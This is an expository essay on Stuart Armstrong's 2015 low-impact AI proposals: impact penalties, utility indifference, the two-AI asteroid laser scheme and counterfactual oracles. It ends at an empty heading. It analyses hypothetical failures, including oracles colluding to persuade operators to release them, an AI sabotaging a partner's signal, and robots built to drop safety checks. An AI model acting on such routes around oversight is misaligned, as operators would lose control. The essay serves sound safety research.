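# Stuart Armstrong's "High impact from low impact" and the combining of low-impact AIs

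## Low-impact AI and the problem of getting useful work from it

On 17 April 2015 Stuart Armstrong posted a short proposal, *High impact from low impact*, on the discussion site LessWrong. Armstrong worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and was also affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley; both studied the risks of very capable AI. The proposal concerns how to get a large effect from AI systems built to change the world as little as possible. In its one example, an asteroid is heading for Earth. One such AI supplies the x-coordinate for aiming a laser at it, another supplies the y-coordinate, and each acts as if the other's message will never get through. The laser can't be aimed with only one coordinate, so each AI can treat its own output as harmless. In fact both coordinates arrive, and the laser destroys the asteroid. The proposal is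 a thought experiment with some mathematics behind it, and no experiment appears to have tested it.

### Why limit impact

The underlying worry is that a powerful AI could pursue a simple goal in harmful ways. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) give three examples of such goals: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI will pursue them roughly as its owners intend, by improving a factory, sorting messages or testing compounds. A very powerful one could take over the Earth's resources and then other planets to make the most paperclips, shut down the internet to stop all spam, or kill the patient to destroy every cancer cell. It could do so without malice, because the goal leaves out nearly everything people care about and the AI is powerful enough to carry out such plans.

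The usual fix is to add what the goal left out: don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone, don't cause a loss of happiness or liberty, and so on. The list has to grow with the AI's power, since a stronger AI has more ways to do harm that nobody thought to write down. Some researchers hope to specify the missing values in full detail, others to have the AI learn them from feedback. Armstrong and Levinstein instead want a general definition of a small change to the world, and an AI that prefers small changes. Such an AI would make a few more paperclips and leave the rest of the world alone, even though nobody had told it what the rest was worth.

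Armstrong thought reduced impact was an easier problem than "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. When a reader asked why, in the discussion under an earlier post, *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, Armstrong replied that coherent extrapolated volition means having to "solve moral problems and their grounding in reality", while reduced impact needs only physics and position. Reduced impact is still hard to define, as the attempts to do so show.

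### The penalty and the baseline

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's overall utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, as

U = u − μR

Here u is the ordinary goal, for example a count of paperclips. R is the impact penalty, which measures how different the world is because the AI is running. The factor μ sets how many units of u each unit of R cancels out. The goal u is also capped at a level the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Without the cap, the AI might always find a further gain in u large enough to outweigh the penalty.

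The AI's impact is measured against a baseline, the world in which it never came on. Armstrong's favourite way to make this baseline precise is to send the start signal down a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and ¬X is the event that the gas blocks it and the AI stays off. The world without the AI is then an ordinary physical possibility to which one can attach probabilities. The designers can make X almost certain, because probabilities conditional on ¬X do not depend on how likely ¬X is. They would also put the AI in a sealed room, to hide whether it is running rather than to contain it, so that its mere existence does not change the future. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) later reported a drawback of this baseline, which is that comparison with inaction can encourage "offsetting",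 where an agent cancels out the effects of its own work.

Everything has a physical impact, since atoms that start in slightly different places end up in very different ones. Some of these differences look important. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on the day of a very close election, which changes the winner. They would still call this low impact, since many other small things could have swung an election that close. So a measure of impact should be based on what one could predict from knowing that the AI was on.

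Their main proposal is coarse graining. Take an enormous number of unrelated facts about the world, millions or billions of them: the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the speed at which Jupiter's moon Io rotates, the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. For any possible world w, let V(w) be the list of values these variables take. Worlds with the same list count as the same world and fall into one cell. The penalty is then the largest change in the probability of any cell:

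R = max |P(V(w) | X) − P(V(w) | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all worlds w. Nobody has to measure the variables. They only define the cells, and the AI itself estimates the two probabilities. Some variables are off limits, such as the AI's own electricity consumption, which would give X away at once. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing at least some of the billions of details, so that the penalty bites before a takeover gets going.

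The formula has two problems. First, R cannot exceed 1 in this version, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, although Armstrong and Levinstein say that R has no upper bound. The deterrent is therefore never larger than μ. Second, the cells are so fine that R can be tiny even when the AI changes everything. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to land in any of a million cells, and that with the AI it is equally likely to land in any of a different million. No cell's probability has changed by more than one in a million, so R is one in a million. The formula does detect an AI that steers the world towards one particular outcome, which is the usual fear. Adding up the differences over all cells would detect the other case too, and Armstrong had suggested something similar in *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*.

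The most serious objection to the approach came from a commenter on that older post, who predicted that an AI with a huge penalty on changes to the world would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects and return the world to the path it would have followed without the AI. The commenter argued that minimising a quantity that depends on the whole world would lead the AI to exert a lot of power. The post contains part of an answer. Armstrong has the AI estimate the probability of each cell with and without it, and only then subtract one estimate from the other. If the AI knows that its existence will shift a hurricane but has no idea where to, the two estimates are the same and there is nothing to cancel. This protects against effects the AI cannot foresee. A more capable AI foresees more of them, so the protection is weakest for the systems the proposal is meant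 for.

Armstrong and Levinstein also sketch other measures: whether knowing X changes the expected value of many different utility functions, how much data about the future an ideal reasoner would need to detect that the AI had ever run, and whether the two probability distributions have a similar overall shape. They do not recommend any of these as final, and *Low impact agency* (2023), a later review, still listed the definition of low impact among the open problems. Another problem is that the AI computes R with its own probability estimates, so if it rewrites the part of itself that makes those estimates, it may change what R means. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact would want its future versions to share that commitment, but admit that this "does not feel fully reassuring".

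### Three ways to let some impact through

Even if all of that worked and R did measure impact, the AI would decline to aim the laser, because a world that an asteroid has struck differs from one it has missed in almost every variable on the list. The same goes for any task whose success matters. Even small successes have wider effects, as people hear that the AI did something, build more AIs like it, write philosophy about it, and change economic policy. The designers want a low *harmful* impact, but they cannot list the harms, which is why they wanted a general penalty. They do usually know what good they are after, and Armstrong and Levinstein try to use that knowledge to make exceptions to the penalty.

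The crudest method makes no exceptions to the impact penalty and instead reduces its weight, μ. The designers start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it gradually until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. The AI might do nothing at a million successive settings, and the next step might then skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. There may also be no useful range. In an invented example, the AI picks whichever of three plans has the highest u − μR. Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0. A modest, helpful plan has u = 0.5 and R = 0.5, since the news that an AI did anything at all already has large effects. A takeover has u = 1 and R = 0.9. As μ falls, the AI does nothing until μ reaches about 1.11, then switches to the takeover. The modest plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below 1, but the takeover beats the modest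 plan whenever μ is below 1.25, so no value of μ selects the modest plan. The numbers are arbitrary, but the same problem can arise whenever a modest plan's impact is large for what it achieves, and publicity alone could make it that large.

A more targeted method exempts the AI's message. Let O be the message the AI sends, for instance the coordinates, and compute the penalty with O held fixed on both sides:

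R = max |P(V(w) | X, O) − P(V(w) | ¬X, O)|

For this to make sense, some message has to come out even when the AI is off, so a source of random noise is set up to produce one. The noise will almost never produce the right coordinates, but any probability above zero is enough. The AI is now not penalized for the consequences of its message, but it is fully penalized for everything else it does. In *No back channels*, Armstrong credits Daniel Dewey with finding a flaw in an early version. Anyone who saw sensible coordinates come out of a machine that was supposedly off would conclude that it had come on by some other route, and the baseline would no longer be a world without the AI. Armstrong fixed this by specifying that the noise itself produced the message.

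The larger flaw is that the penalty does nothing to make the message O safe, and O may be the most dangerous thing a clever AI can produce. One commenter pointed out that the AI could aim the laser to shrink the comet in that post's example and send the remainder into a city. Armstrong agreed that the channel needs other safeguards, and described the design as an AI with no back channels rather than a truly low-impact one. Short messages help, since a pair of coordinates gives the AI fewer ways to cause harm than a page of advice. By 2015 Armstrong was saying that the whole device "feels like cheating".

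The remaining method tries to make the penalty cover the message again. A second source of sensible messages, such as a person or a chatbot, answers if the AI stays off, so a coherent message is no longer evidence that the AI ran. By itself, this only teaches the AI to imitate the other source perfectly. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore condition the penalty on a later announcement, A, that the advice was good, rather than on the message. In their example, one of a thousand stocks is chosen by the AI if it is on and by a random draw if it is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock beat all the others, so P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. The penalty compares the world where the AI picked the winner with the world where luck did. Both contain the same winning stock, so the AI isn't penalized for the success, but it is penalized for any other effects it adds. They call this a "probability pump"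 because it makes an outcome that could have happened anyway more likely.

This is the most attractive of the three, but it is limited by how likely success is by chance, here 1/1000. The lucky world serves as the standard of what is normal, so it should be fairly normal itself. If a laser needs each of two coordinates right to one part in a million, a random pair succeeds once in a trillion tries, and a world where that happened would be a very odd standard. The method suits tasks where a good answer is hard to identify but not hard to hit by chance. It also needs a success that people can recognise and announce.

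### Acting on an assumption without believing it

The asteroid scheme takes another route, which needs an AI that behaves as if something were false while knowing it is true. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had already provided a method for this. It starts with a guard ready to detonate explosives if an AI turns on its makers. A clever AI will disable the detonator first, but it has no reason to if it values the explosives going off and not going off equally. Armstrong adds a correction to the AI's utility in one set of worlds so that its expected value matches the other set, and proves that the AI's decisions before the event are then the same whatever the event's probability.

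A simpler version gives the AI a fixed utility C in every world where some event Y happens, whatever it does there. In the asteroid case Y is the event that the other AI's message gets through. The expected utility of an action a is then

P(Y)·C + P(¬Y)·u(a | ¬Y)

The first term and the positive factor P(¬Y) are the same for every action, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one that maximizes u(a | ¬Y). If P(¬Y) is one in a million, and two actions would score 0.9 and 0.2 given ¬Y, their expected utilities differ by only 0.0000007. Since there is no other difference between them, the AI picks the first action, as it would if it were certain of ¬Y, even though its beliefs stay accurate.

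Armstrong's physical illustration uses the wire and the gas again. A signal goes down the wire to switch on a second AI, which responds only to a specific hundred-digit binary code. The first AI's utility is constant unless the gas overwrites the signal with random digits, a freak event that Armstrong calls a thermodynamic miracle. In those worlds, the chance that the random digits match the code is one in 2^100. So the first AI plans as though the second will stay off, even though it expects the code to get through. When the code does arrive, the first AI's actions still count in worlds where the gas replaced the code with an identical one by pure chance, so it carries on as if that had happened.

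*Utility vs Probability* shows that this is an extreme case of a more general relationship between probability and utility. When an AI chooses between two actions, doubling the odds of an event has the same effect on its choice as doubling the stakes in the worlds where the event happens, because probability and utility enter the expected-utility calculation only as a product. Indifference multiplies the stakes by zero, which has the same effect as setting the event's probability to zero. Armstrong prefers to adjust the utility because false beliefs are dangerous to install and may not last. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) formalizes the idea as "effective disbelief" and illustrates it with a coin. An agent certain that the coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds, and so will an agent that lacks this certainty but whose reward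 is fixed whenever the coin lands heads.

All of this depends on the AI being unable to affect Y. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an event "unriggable", meaning that its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Under the numbers above, with C = 0 and an action worth 0.9 given ¬Y, the AI expects a utility of 0.0000009 if P(¬Y) stays at one in a million. If it can jam the other AI's signal and raise P(¬Y) to one half, it expects 0.45, so it has an incentive to sabotage its partner. If C is very high, it will instead work to make sure that Y happens.

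One can try to choose C so that the AI expects the same utility either way. *Utility vs Probability* gives two reasons why this is hard. The right value of C depends on the AI's probability estimates, so nobody can set it from outside. And a value that makes the AI indifferent at the start may not keep it indifferent. For example, if Y is a coin flip and someone the AI dislikes bets on it, the AI will start to care how the coin lands. The full indifference method corrects for every such history separately, which makes it complex. For the asteroid, it seems simpler to keep each AI away from the other's wire.

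Armstrong developed these pieces over about three years. *The mathematics of reduced impact* included coarse graining by about 2012. A February 2013 post on "domesticating" reduced-impact AIs described a machine encased in clouds of chaotic antimatter, a feature that *No back channels* then dropped. *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong's index of the posts, dates "False thermodynamic miracles" to 5 March 2015 and *Utility vs Probability* to 27 March, three weeks before the asteroid proposal. Armstrong's paper with Levinstein collected most of this work. Its title page is dated 2015, but it reached arXiv only in May 2017, when Armstrong announced it in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. Replying to a sceptical reader under the April post, Armstrong explained why one would combine a penalty with a pretended belief. He said that deflecting the asteroid without undue impact on the world is hard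 to define. Reduced impact seemed easier to define, and false belief "much easier", so combining the two might produce the hard thing without anyone having to define it.

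## Armstrong's case: two AIs that each act as if the other were silent

The April 2015 post labels the two AIs X and Y. Armstrong and Levinstein call them Alice and Bob, and use X to mean that Alice is on and Y to mean that Bob is on.

1. The designers start Alice and Bob separately, each through a signal that has a tiny chance of failing.
2. They ask Alice for the laser's x-coordinate and Bob for its y-coordinate.
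3. They make Alice indifferent to what happens in worlds where Bob is on, so that only the worlds where Bob is off affect its choices. In those worlds Alice gains utility for the correct x-coordinate and loses it for having an impact. Bob's instructions are the same with the names swapped.
4. With Bob off, the laser has no y-coordinate and will miss whatever Alice does. The correct x-coordinate is therefore harmless, and Alice outputs it. Bob outputs the correct y-coordinate for the same reason.
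5. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser gets both coordinates and destroys the asteroid.

If each signal fails one time in a million, both coordinates arrive with a probability of about 0.999998. Alice can know this and be nearly certain that the laser will hit. Alice has no reason to prevent the hit, because it values all worlds in which Bob is on equally.

The approach appeals to Armstrong because the designers need to define only a general measure of impact and an event on a wire. Neither AI needs to learn that saving the Earth is good.

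The scheme also keeps the AI's message under the impact penalty, unlike the designs that exempt it. Using the coarse-graining measure, Alice's penalty would be

R = max |P(V(w) | X, ¬Y) − P(V(w) | ¬X, ¬Y)|

which compares Alice on with Alice off, in both cases with Bob off. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the designers can still rule out harms such as "sneaking something dangerous into the coordinates". That is right for any harm the x-coordinate could do by itself, but not for harm that takes both coordinates. Suppose two x-coordinates both count as correct, one for the asteroid's centre and one for its edge, and a hit on the edge would send a large fragment into a city. With Bob off the laser misses either way, so Alice has no reason to prefer the centre. The designers would have to write that preference into the goal u, and the penalty was supposed to spare them from listing such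 things.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the asteroid will hit the Earth with probability 0.9, or 0.09 if the laser gets both coordinates right. Alice earns 1 for a correct coordinate, μ is 10, and R is the change in the probability of a hit. She scores 0 if she stays silent.

| Chance that the right y-coordinate arrives | R if Alice gives the right x | Alice's score |
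|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 − 8.1 = −7.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.162 | 1 − 1.62 = −0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 |
| 0.001 | 0.00081 | 1 − 0.0081 ≈ 0.99 |

An ordinary low-impact AI that expected Bob to succeed would be in the first row and stay silent. If noise replaces Bob's answer with one of 1,000 possible values at random, Alice is in the last row and answers. The break-even chance is 1/(0.81μ), or about 0.12.

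The same formula shows how strict the penalty can be. With 1,000 possible y-values, Alice still answers at any μ below about 1,235, and with a million values μ could be over a million. The scheme therefore suits precise tasks, because a random coordinate almost never completes them. The "probability pump" instead needs success by luck to be fairly normal.

One reader of the April post objected that Alice must give some probability to the right y-coordinate arriving another way. In the example this does no harm as long as the probability is below 0.12, but it could easily be higher. If Bob's signal failed with an asteroid on the way, people would restart Bob or work out y themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein mention a similar problem in a footnote, that people whose AI fails to start will probably just try again. The designers could redefine Y to include later attempts, but Y would then depend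 on what people do next, which Alice might be able to influence. Indifference works only for events the AI cannot affect. A better fix is to send both coordinates moments before the laser's only shot, which leaves no time for a second attempt.

The same reader asked why anyone would tell Alice about Bob when they could ask only for the x-coordinate. That would work with an AI that never wondered why someone wanted only one coordinate. A second reader thought that a capable AI would suspect a trick and give a wrong coordinate if the suspicion was strong enough. In the example, a suspicion of 12% would be enough to stop an ordinary low-impact AI from answering. The scheme uses indifference instead of deception because Alice can then be almost certain that Bob is on and still answer, as long as it leaves some chance that Bob is off.

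Another comment suggested that an AI unable to trust its inputs might kill everyone so that nobody could trick it into a large impact again. Alice has no such motive, because nobody has tricked it, and killing everyone would have an enormous impact in the worlds that Alice counts.

It is less clear that indifference avoids the other dangers of false beliefs. In the comments on *Utility vs Probability*, a reader asked Armstrong for one case where changing an AI's utility would lead to different behaviour than changing its beliefs. Armstrong answered that the proposals for false beliefs "all seemed to fail, so this felt safer", and later added that changing one probability means adjusting many others to match. Someone pointed out in reply that doubling the probability of every world where an event happens keeps the rest consistent and has exactly the same effect as the change in utility. So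 Alice's beliefs stay accurate, but she will still make any mistake that follows from acting as if Bob were off.

### Splitting a yes-or-no answer

Most answers, unlike an aim, don't divide naturally into two useless halves. The LessWrong user jimrandomh found a way to split the answer to any yes-or-no question Q, even though half of a one-bit answer seems to make no sense. The method uses a second question H that is unimportant and unrelated to Q. The AIs can answer H but humans cannot, and to humans yes and no seem equally likely.

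Here 1 means yes and 0 means no. Bob outputs H. Alice outputs Q XOR H, where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who has both outputs can XOR them to get Q. For example, if Q and H are both yes, Alice outputs 0 and Bob outputs 1. These differ, so the answer is yes. Each AI acts as if the other's output will be a coin flip.

Neither output alone gives any information about Q. Bob's doesn't depend on Q. Alice's is 1 when exactly one of Q and H is yes, and since H is equally likely to be yes or no, seeing her output doesn't change the odds on Q. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad, with H as the key.

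The protection weakens if H is not 50% likely. Suppose P(H) is 0.6 and a reader starts out thinking Q is 50% likely. If Alice outputs 1, the reader should now put Q at 40%, and if Alice outputs 0, at 60%. That is only about 0.03 bits of information, but someone trading on the answer could use it. Alice would count the effects of this leak as impact and might stay silent on an important question. A longer answer also needs a new H for each bit. If Alice used the same H for two questions, anyone could compare the two outputs and learn whether the answers matched.

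The extension makes the scheme much more general, since a string of bits can encode any message. It also makes Bob look unnecessary, because Bob's only job is to supply a bit that Alice knows and the humans do not. A coin flip in a sealed envelope would do the same, if Alice could see the result and acted as if someone would burn the envelope unopened.

### Whether one AI is enough

A reader of the April post had already raised the point that designers who can make an AI act on any assumption have no need to split the task. Armstrong's reply, about combining two things that are easy to define, gives a reason to pair low impact with a pretended assumption, but not a reason to use two AIs.

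About seven weeks later, Armstrong posted a version with one AI. *An oracle standard trick* (2015) deals with oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions. It recommends sending every oracle's answers through a noisy channel by default, so that the oracle acts as if nobody will ever read them. Such an oracle has no reason to put anything manipulative in its answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, developed this into a full design called the counterfactual oracle. The operators ask for the value of some measurable quantity F, and the oracle produces an answer o. Usually the system then shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" E happens instead. Nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the real value of F and scores the oracle on how close it came. The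 reward is

R′ = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. S is a scoring rule that rewards honest estimates, such as −(F − o)². The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Manipulating a reader earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there is a reader.

They tested this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, the company made a fixed profit. If people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero on the erased predictions and stayed above zero on the others. For a company with a fixed profit of 6, the network learns to predict 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the prediction. The experiment confirms that the training matches the formula. No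 oracle in it could manipulate anyone, so it does not test the safety claim.

This design looks simpler than Alice and Bob for the asteroid problem. The operators ask one oracle where the asteroid will be when the laser fires. That position is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer, and the operators can check it with a telescope in the rare cases when the answer is erased. The oracle provides both coordinates, and nobody has to define impact. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a graph of causes and effects and finds that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because nothing in that world affects its reward. In the variant in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the AI's planning model of the world, so people don't have to lose any real answers.

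The counterfactual oracle does worse on questions where the answer changes the outcome. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the person asking always knew they would read the answer, so a prediction that assumes otherwise describes the wrong world. It argues instead for predictions that remain true after someone reads them. For the company above that would be 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. Often several predictions pass this test, and an oracle that chooses among them helps decide what happens. A reader of the 2015 oracle post noticed a related problem. The more people rely on an oracle, the less its answers apply to them, because each answer would describe a world that had suddenly lost its best source of predictions. Alice and Bob have the same problem when Q is about the future, because Alice answers it for a world where Bob's half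 never arrives and nobody learns the answer.

Still, a second AI can add a check that the oracle lacks. The oracle counts only worlds in which nobody reads its answer, so it has no motive to make the answer harmful or to avoid one that would do harm by accident. Alice counts only worlds in which people do read the x-coordinate, and it loses utility if reading the coordinate has large effects. This check is useful when each half means something by itself, but useless in the XOR version, where each half is a meaningless bit. Alice is also penalized for anything it does outside the output channel, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. However, a single AI could have that penalty too.

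The other advantage is that Alice and Bob would have no reason to collude. Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which is safe because it can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. Suppose the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits but need 10, so they ask two oracles for half each. If they can't check one half without the other, the oracles could each send half of a message that persuades its reader to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise using such oracles only for questions whose parts the operators can check one at a time. Alice, by contrast, gains nothing in any world where Bob's half arrives, including worlds where the combined message sets them both free. Two halves could still be dangerous together by coincidence, but neither AI would be aiming for that. This seems a better argument for having two AIs than the asteroid example,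 which one oracle could handle.

### Planning for a world that is about to end

Alice measures her impact only in worlds where Bob is off, and in those worlds the laser misses and the asteroid probably hits. One reader pointed out that long-term harm therefore adds little to her measured impact. Alice might start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computing hardware, and sell only to people who would not want their money back before the asteroid was due. In the worlds she counts, the asteroid arrives before the scheme collapses, so the scheme changes hardly anything. In the real world, the asteroid never arrives and the scheme collapses.

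The earlier numbers show how large the distortion is. Let R now also count changes in later events, and suppose the scheme is certain to cause a financial crisis if the Earth survives. With both coordinates right, the Earth survives with probability 0.91, so Alice's penalty for the crisis should be 9.1. With Bob off, the Earth survives with probability 0.1, and her penalty is only 1. That penalty would fall to 0.1 if the asteroid were 99% likely to hit, and to zero if it were certain to hit.

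Armstrong does not seem to have answered this comment. One possible repair is for Alice to count only worlds where Bob is off and the asteroid misses the Earth anyway. But an asteroid that will miss is on a slightly different path, so Alice would give a slightly different coordinate. The oracle post has a similar difficulty. Armstrong suggests there that if an oracle's score depends on how its first reader reacts, the designers could isolate that reader and have the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before the reader can talk to anyone. A commenter asked whether the imminent bomb would affect the oracle's other answers. Armstrong replied that the oracle has no inaccurate beliefs. That is true, but its answers still depend on the assumption it acts on. The objection is weaker for tasks where failure would leave the world much as it was, since later harms then count almost in full,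 but the scheme is most tempting for emergencies.

### What counts as a correct coordinate

In a comment on Armstrong's announcement of the paper with Levinstein, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the asteroid problem needs the scheme. She argued that if the designers have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe oracle that only does mathematics and have it solve the equations. If they have no such model and want the AI to work out the physics, asking for the "correct x coordinate" can be dangerous, because the AI might exploit some unintended way of influencing the world.

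Another reader replied that the asteroid only illustrates how two uncoordinated AIs can keep their impact low. That answers the first half of Kosoy's comment, since nobody can write down equations for many tasks. The second half is harder to dismiss, because the designers cannot define a correct x-coordinate as one that destroys the asteroid. In the worlds Alice counts, the laser always misses. They need some other test of correctness, and Alice will aim to pass that test, whether or not this requires the right coordinate. If a machine compares Alice's number with a telescope reading, for example, Alice could pass by tampering with the telescope.

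The impact penalty should prevent this tampering if it would have large effects with Bob off, but it does nothing about effects that appear only with Bob on. Armstrong's example in *high impact from low impact continued* is a robot Alice could build that outputs the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on.

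## The case that the scheme fails once the AIs can act in the world

Armstrong described this robot on 28 April 2015, eleven days after the original proposal, and called it a critical flaw. A robot that gives the right x-coordinate when Bob is off and starts a war when Bob is on would satisfy Alice. Alice does not want a war, but its indifference gives it no reason to prevent one. Neglect would be enough to cause harm, because Alice would spend no effort on how its robot behaves around Bob. If a robot that drops its safety checks on meeting Bob were slightly easier to build, Alice would build that one.

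A sealed AI that sends a single number has little room for this. But few useful tasks come down to sending a number.

### Two robots that see each other

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a simpler failure. If Alice and Bob are robots that can move around, each will see that the other is running. Each must still act as if the other were off, so it has to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour probably becomes undefined.

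The scheme already lets Alice be almost certain that Bob is on, but that prior certainty drops out of Alice's calculation. Seeing Bob still affects the calculation, because it changes what the world must be like if Bob is off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when Bob is off, a camera fault shows Alice a second robot once in a million cases, and people send a replacement for Bob once in 100,000. After seeing a second robot, Alice acts as if the replacement is there with probability 10/11, or 91%. The replacement would supply the y-coordinate, and in the earlier example Alice stops answering once the chance of a correct y-coordinate passes 12%, so Alice refuses to aim even while watching Bob at work.

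For tasks like this, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that Alice write a subagent whose goals use general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", that apply whether or not Bob is on. The subagent could then meet Bob's robot without confusion. The difficulty is getting Alice to use such concepts, which Armstrong attempted several times between April and July 2015.

### Hiding the assumption from an observer

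Armstrong's April post already contained a possible safeguard. Alice's robot has to be safe if Bob is off, and since Alice can't predict everything the robot will meet, Armstrong expected it to be safe in a fairly general way. If it also behaves the same whether or not Bob is on, it should be safe in both cases. To encourage this consistency, he would add a third term to Alice's utility, besides the task and the impact penalty. The term involves a hypothetical superintelligent observer who reads everything Alice outputs and knows that Alice is assuming some event won't happen, but not which event. Alice loses utility if the observer could work out that the event is Bob being on, for example because the robot has a special routine for meeting Bob.

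The idea comes from an earlier post by Armstrong, *Restrictions that are hard to hack*, which compares an AI to a noisy child. A parent wants the child to play quietly and warns that there will be a check, but the child knows the parent only looks in at midnight. The child can play quietly all evening, or it can make noise until 23:59, go silent for two minutes and start again. The second option obeys the letter of the rule but reveals far more about what the rule was. Armstrong hoped to define obeying the spirit of a rule as behaving in a way that makes the rule hard to deduce.

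Armstrong later added an example where this goes wrong. Given a rule that all paperclips must contain gold, a subagent might aim to make paperclips of a certain commercial value, for which gold is the best material. Or it might aim to leave its iron unpurified, so that a few gold atoms remain. Neither goal is stated in terms of gold and both satisfy the rule, but they lead to very different behaviour. Blowing up the planet would also reveal very little about most rules. In the comments, Armstrong called the approach "very wobbly" and wrote, "I no longer give it much potential."

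The output the designers want could also fail the test, along with the dangerous robot, because an observer can learn from it what Alice assumes. If the observer knows that Alice avoids large impacts and sees it give a correct coordinate for destroying an asteroid, the observer can infer that Alice assumes the laser will miss, which points to the missing y-coordinate.

### The president who does not die

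In June 2015 Armstrong restated the problem without the laser. An AI is "nice" in every world where the US president dies on 1 April, and its designers also want it to be nice if the president lives. They have no definition of niceness, so they can't ask for it directly. Niceness stood in for low impact. Armstrong chose a very public event so that the designers couldn't rely on a signal that a wire might fail to carry. He then listed six solutions that don't work.

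An AI that is nice if the president dies will not necessarily be nice if the president lives. Suppose the vice president is a warmonger who would start a nuclear war as president. A nice AI could plan to launch a coup if the vice president takes over, which is also fine if the president lives. It could also plan to launch a coup on 2 April, whoever is in office. The two plans are the same if the president dies on 1 April, but if the president lives, the second one overthrows a government for no reason.

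An AI made to believe that the president is dead, whatever the evidence, stays in the conditions where it is nice, but it has to explain why the president seems to be alive. It concludes that there is a conspiracy, which seems larger and more powerful each time the AI fails to expose it. If someone produces evidence that no conspiracy could fake, the AI decides that the laws of physics are wrong. It still tries to be nice, but its actions are suited to a world that doesn't exist. Daniel Dewey suggested a variant in which the AI keeps accurate models and changes the one fact just before each prediction. If the president's death would have led to a nuclear war, this AI walks through an intact Paris and digs under the "rubble" of a barracks that is still standing. Indifference has a similar effect on Alice.

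Another idea was to let the AI's decisions depend only on facts such as "nuclear war", and never directly on whether the president died. This has the same flaw as the asteroid scheme. Without finding out anything itself, the AI can decide to build a second AI that finds out whether the president died and acts accordingly.

The last attempt restricted the AI's values in the same way. This works if the facts are sensible, but nothing rules out a "fact" defined as nuclear war if the president dies and peace if the president lives. An AI that tries to prevent this "fact" would try to prevent nuclear war if the president dies, but would try to prevent peace if the president lives.

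### Grue and the measure of naturalness

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this kind of concept famous with the word "grue". In Armstrong's version, an object is grue if it is green at certain times and blue at all others, and "bleen" is the reverse. Someone who started with grue and bleen would need a two-part definition for green, as grue at those times and bleen at the others, so they could call green contrived for the same reason we might call grue contrived.

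Armstrong concludes that whether a concept is natural depends on the world as well as the definition. He imagines a planet with green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there look blue when the blue sun is up and green when it is down, so the inhabitants would find "grue" a useful word for what we call white. On Earth, people in a lit basement can see that an object is green without knowing the time, but to tell that it is currently grue, they normally need to know both its colour and the time.

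This became a formula. Let Y be the event that Bob is on, Z the concept to test, and e a piece of evidence. With ∧ for "and", let

L(e) = log [ P(Y∧Z | e) · P(¬Y∧¬Z | e) / ( P(Y∧¬Z | e) · P(¬Y∧Z | e) ) ]

L measures how strongly Y and Z go together. Evidence that bears only on Y, or only on Z, leaves L unchanged because its effects cancel. So if Z is natural, L should be the same whatever the evidence. Armstrong measures how unnatural Z is by the variance of L over the possible evidence, so a perfectly natural concept scores zero.

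For example, suppose Y has probability 1/2 and is independent of Z′, "there is a nuclear war". The probability of Z′ is 0.5 given some evidence and 0.9 given other evidence.

| Concept Z | L when P(Z′) = 0.5 | L when P(Z′) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Z′ (war) | 0 | 0 |
| Y XOR Z′ (war or Bob on, but not both) | 0 | log(0.05² / 0.45²) ≈ −4.4 |

If both kinds of evidence are equally likely, the variance is zero for "war" and about 4.8 for the artificial concept.

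Armstrong points out that with real evidence the variance is never exactly zero, because somebody will always write a sentence that ties an object's colour to the time of day. He found no principled cutoff. A concept could also score well by being natural in nearly all cases and artificial in rare ones. He therefore required that no concept more natural than this one could take its place, but was unsure that he had defined this requirement correctly.

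The measure can also count a signal as perfectly natural when it is almost a copy of Y. Suppose Z is a signal that indicates with 99% accuracy whether Bob is on. L is then log(99²), or about 9.2, whatever people learn separately about Bob or the signal, so its variance is zero. The formula measures how much the link between Y and Z varies, not how strong it is.

### The July 2015 design

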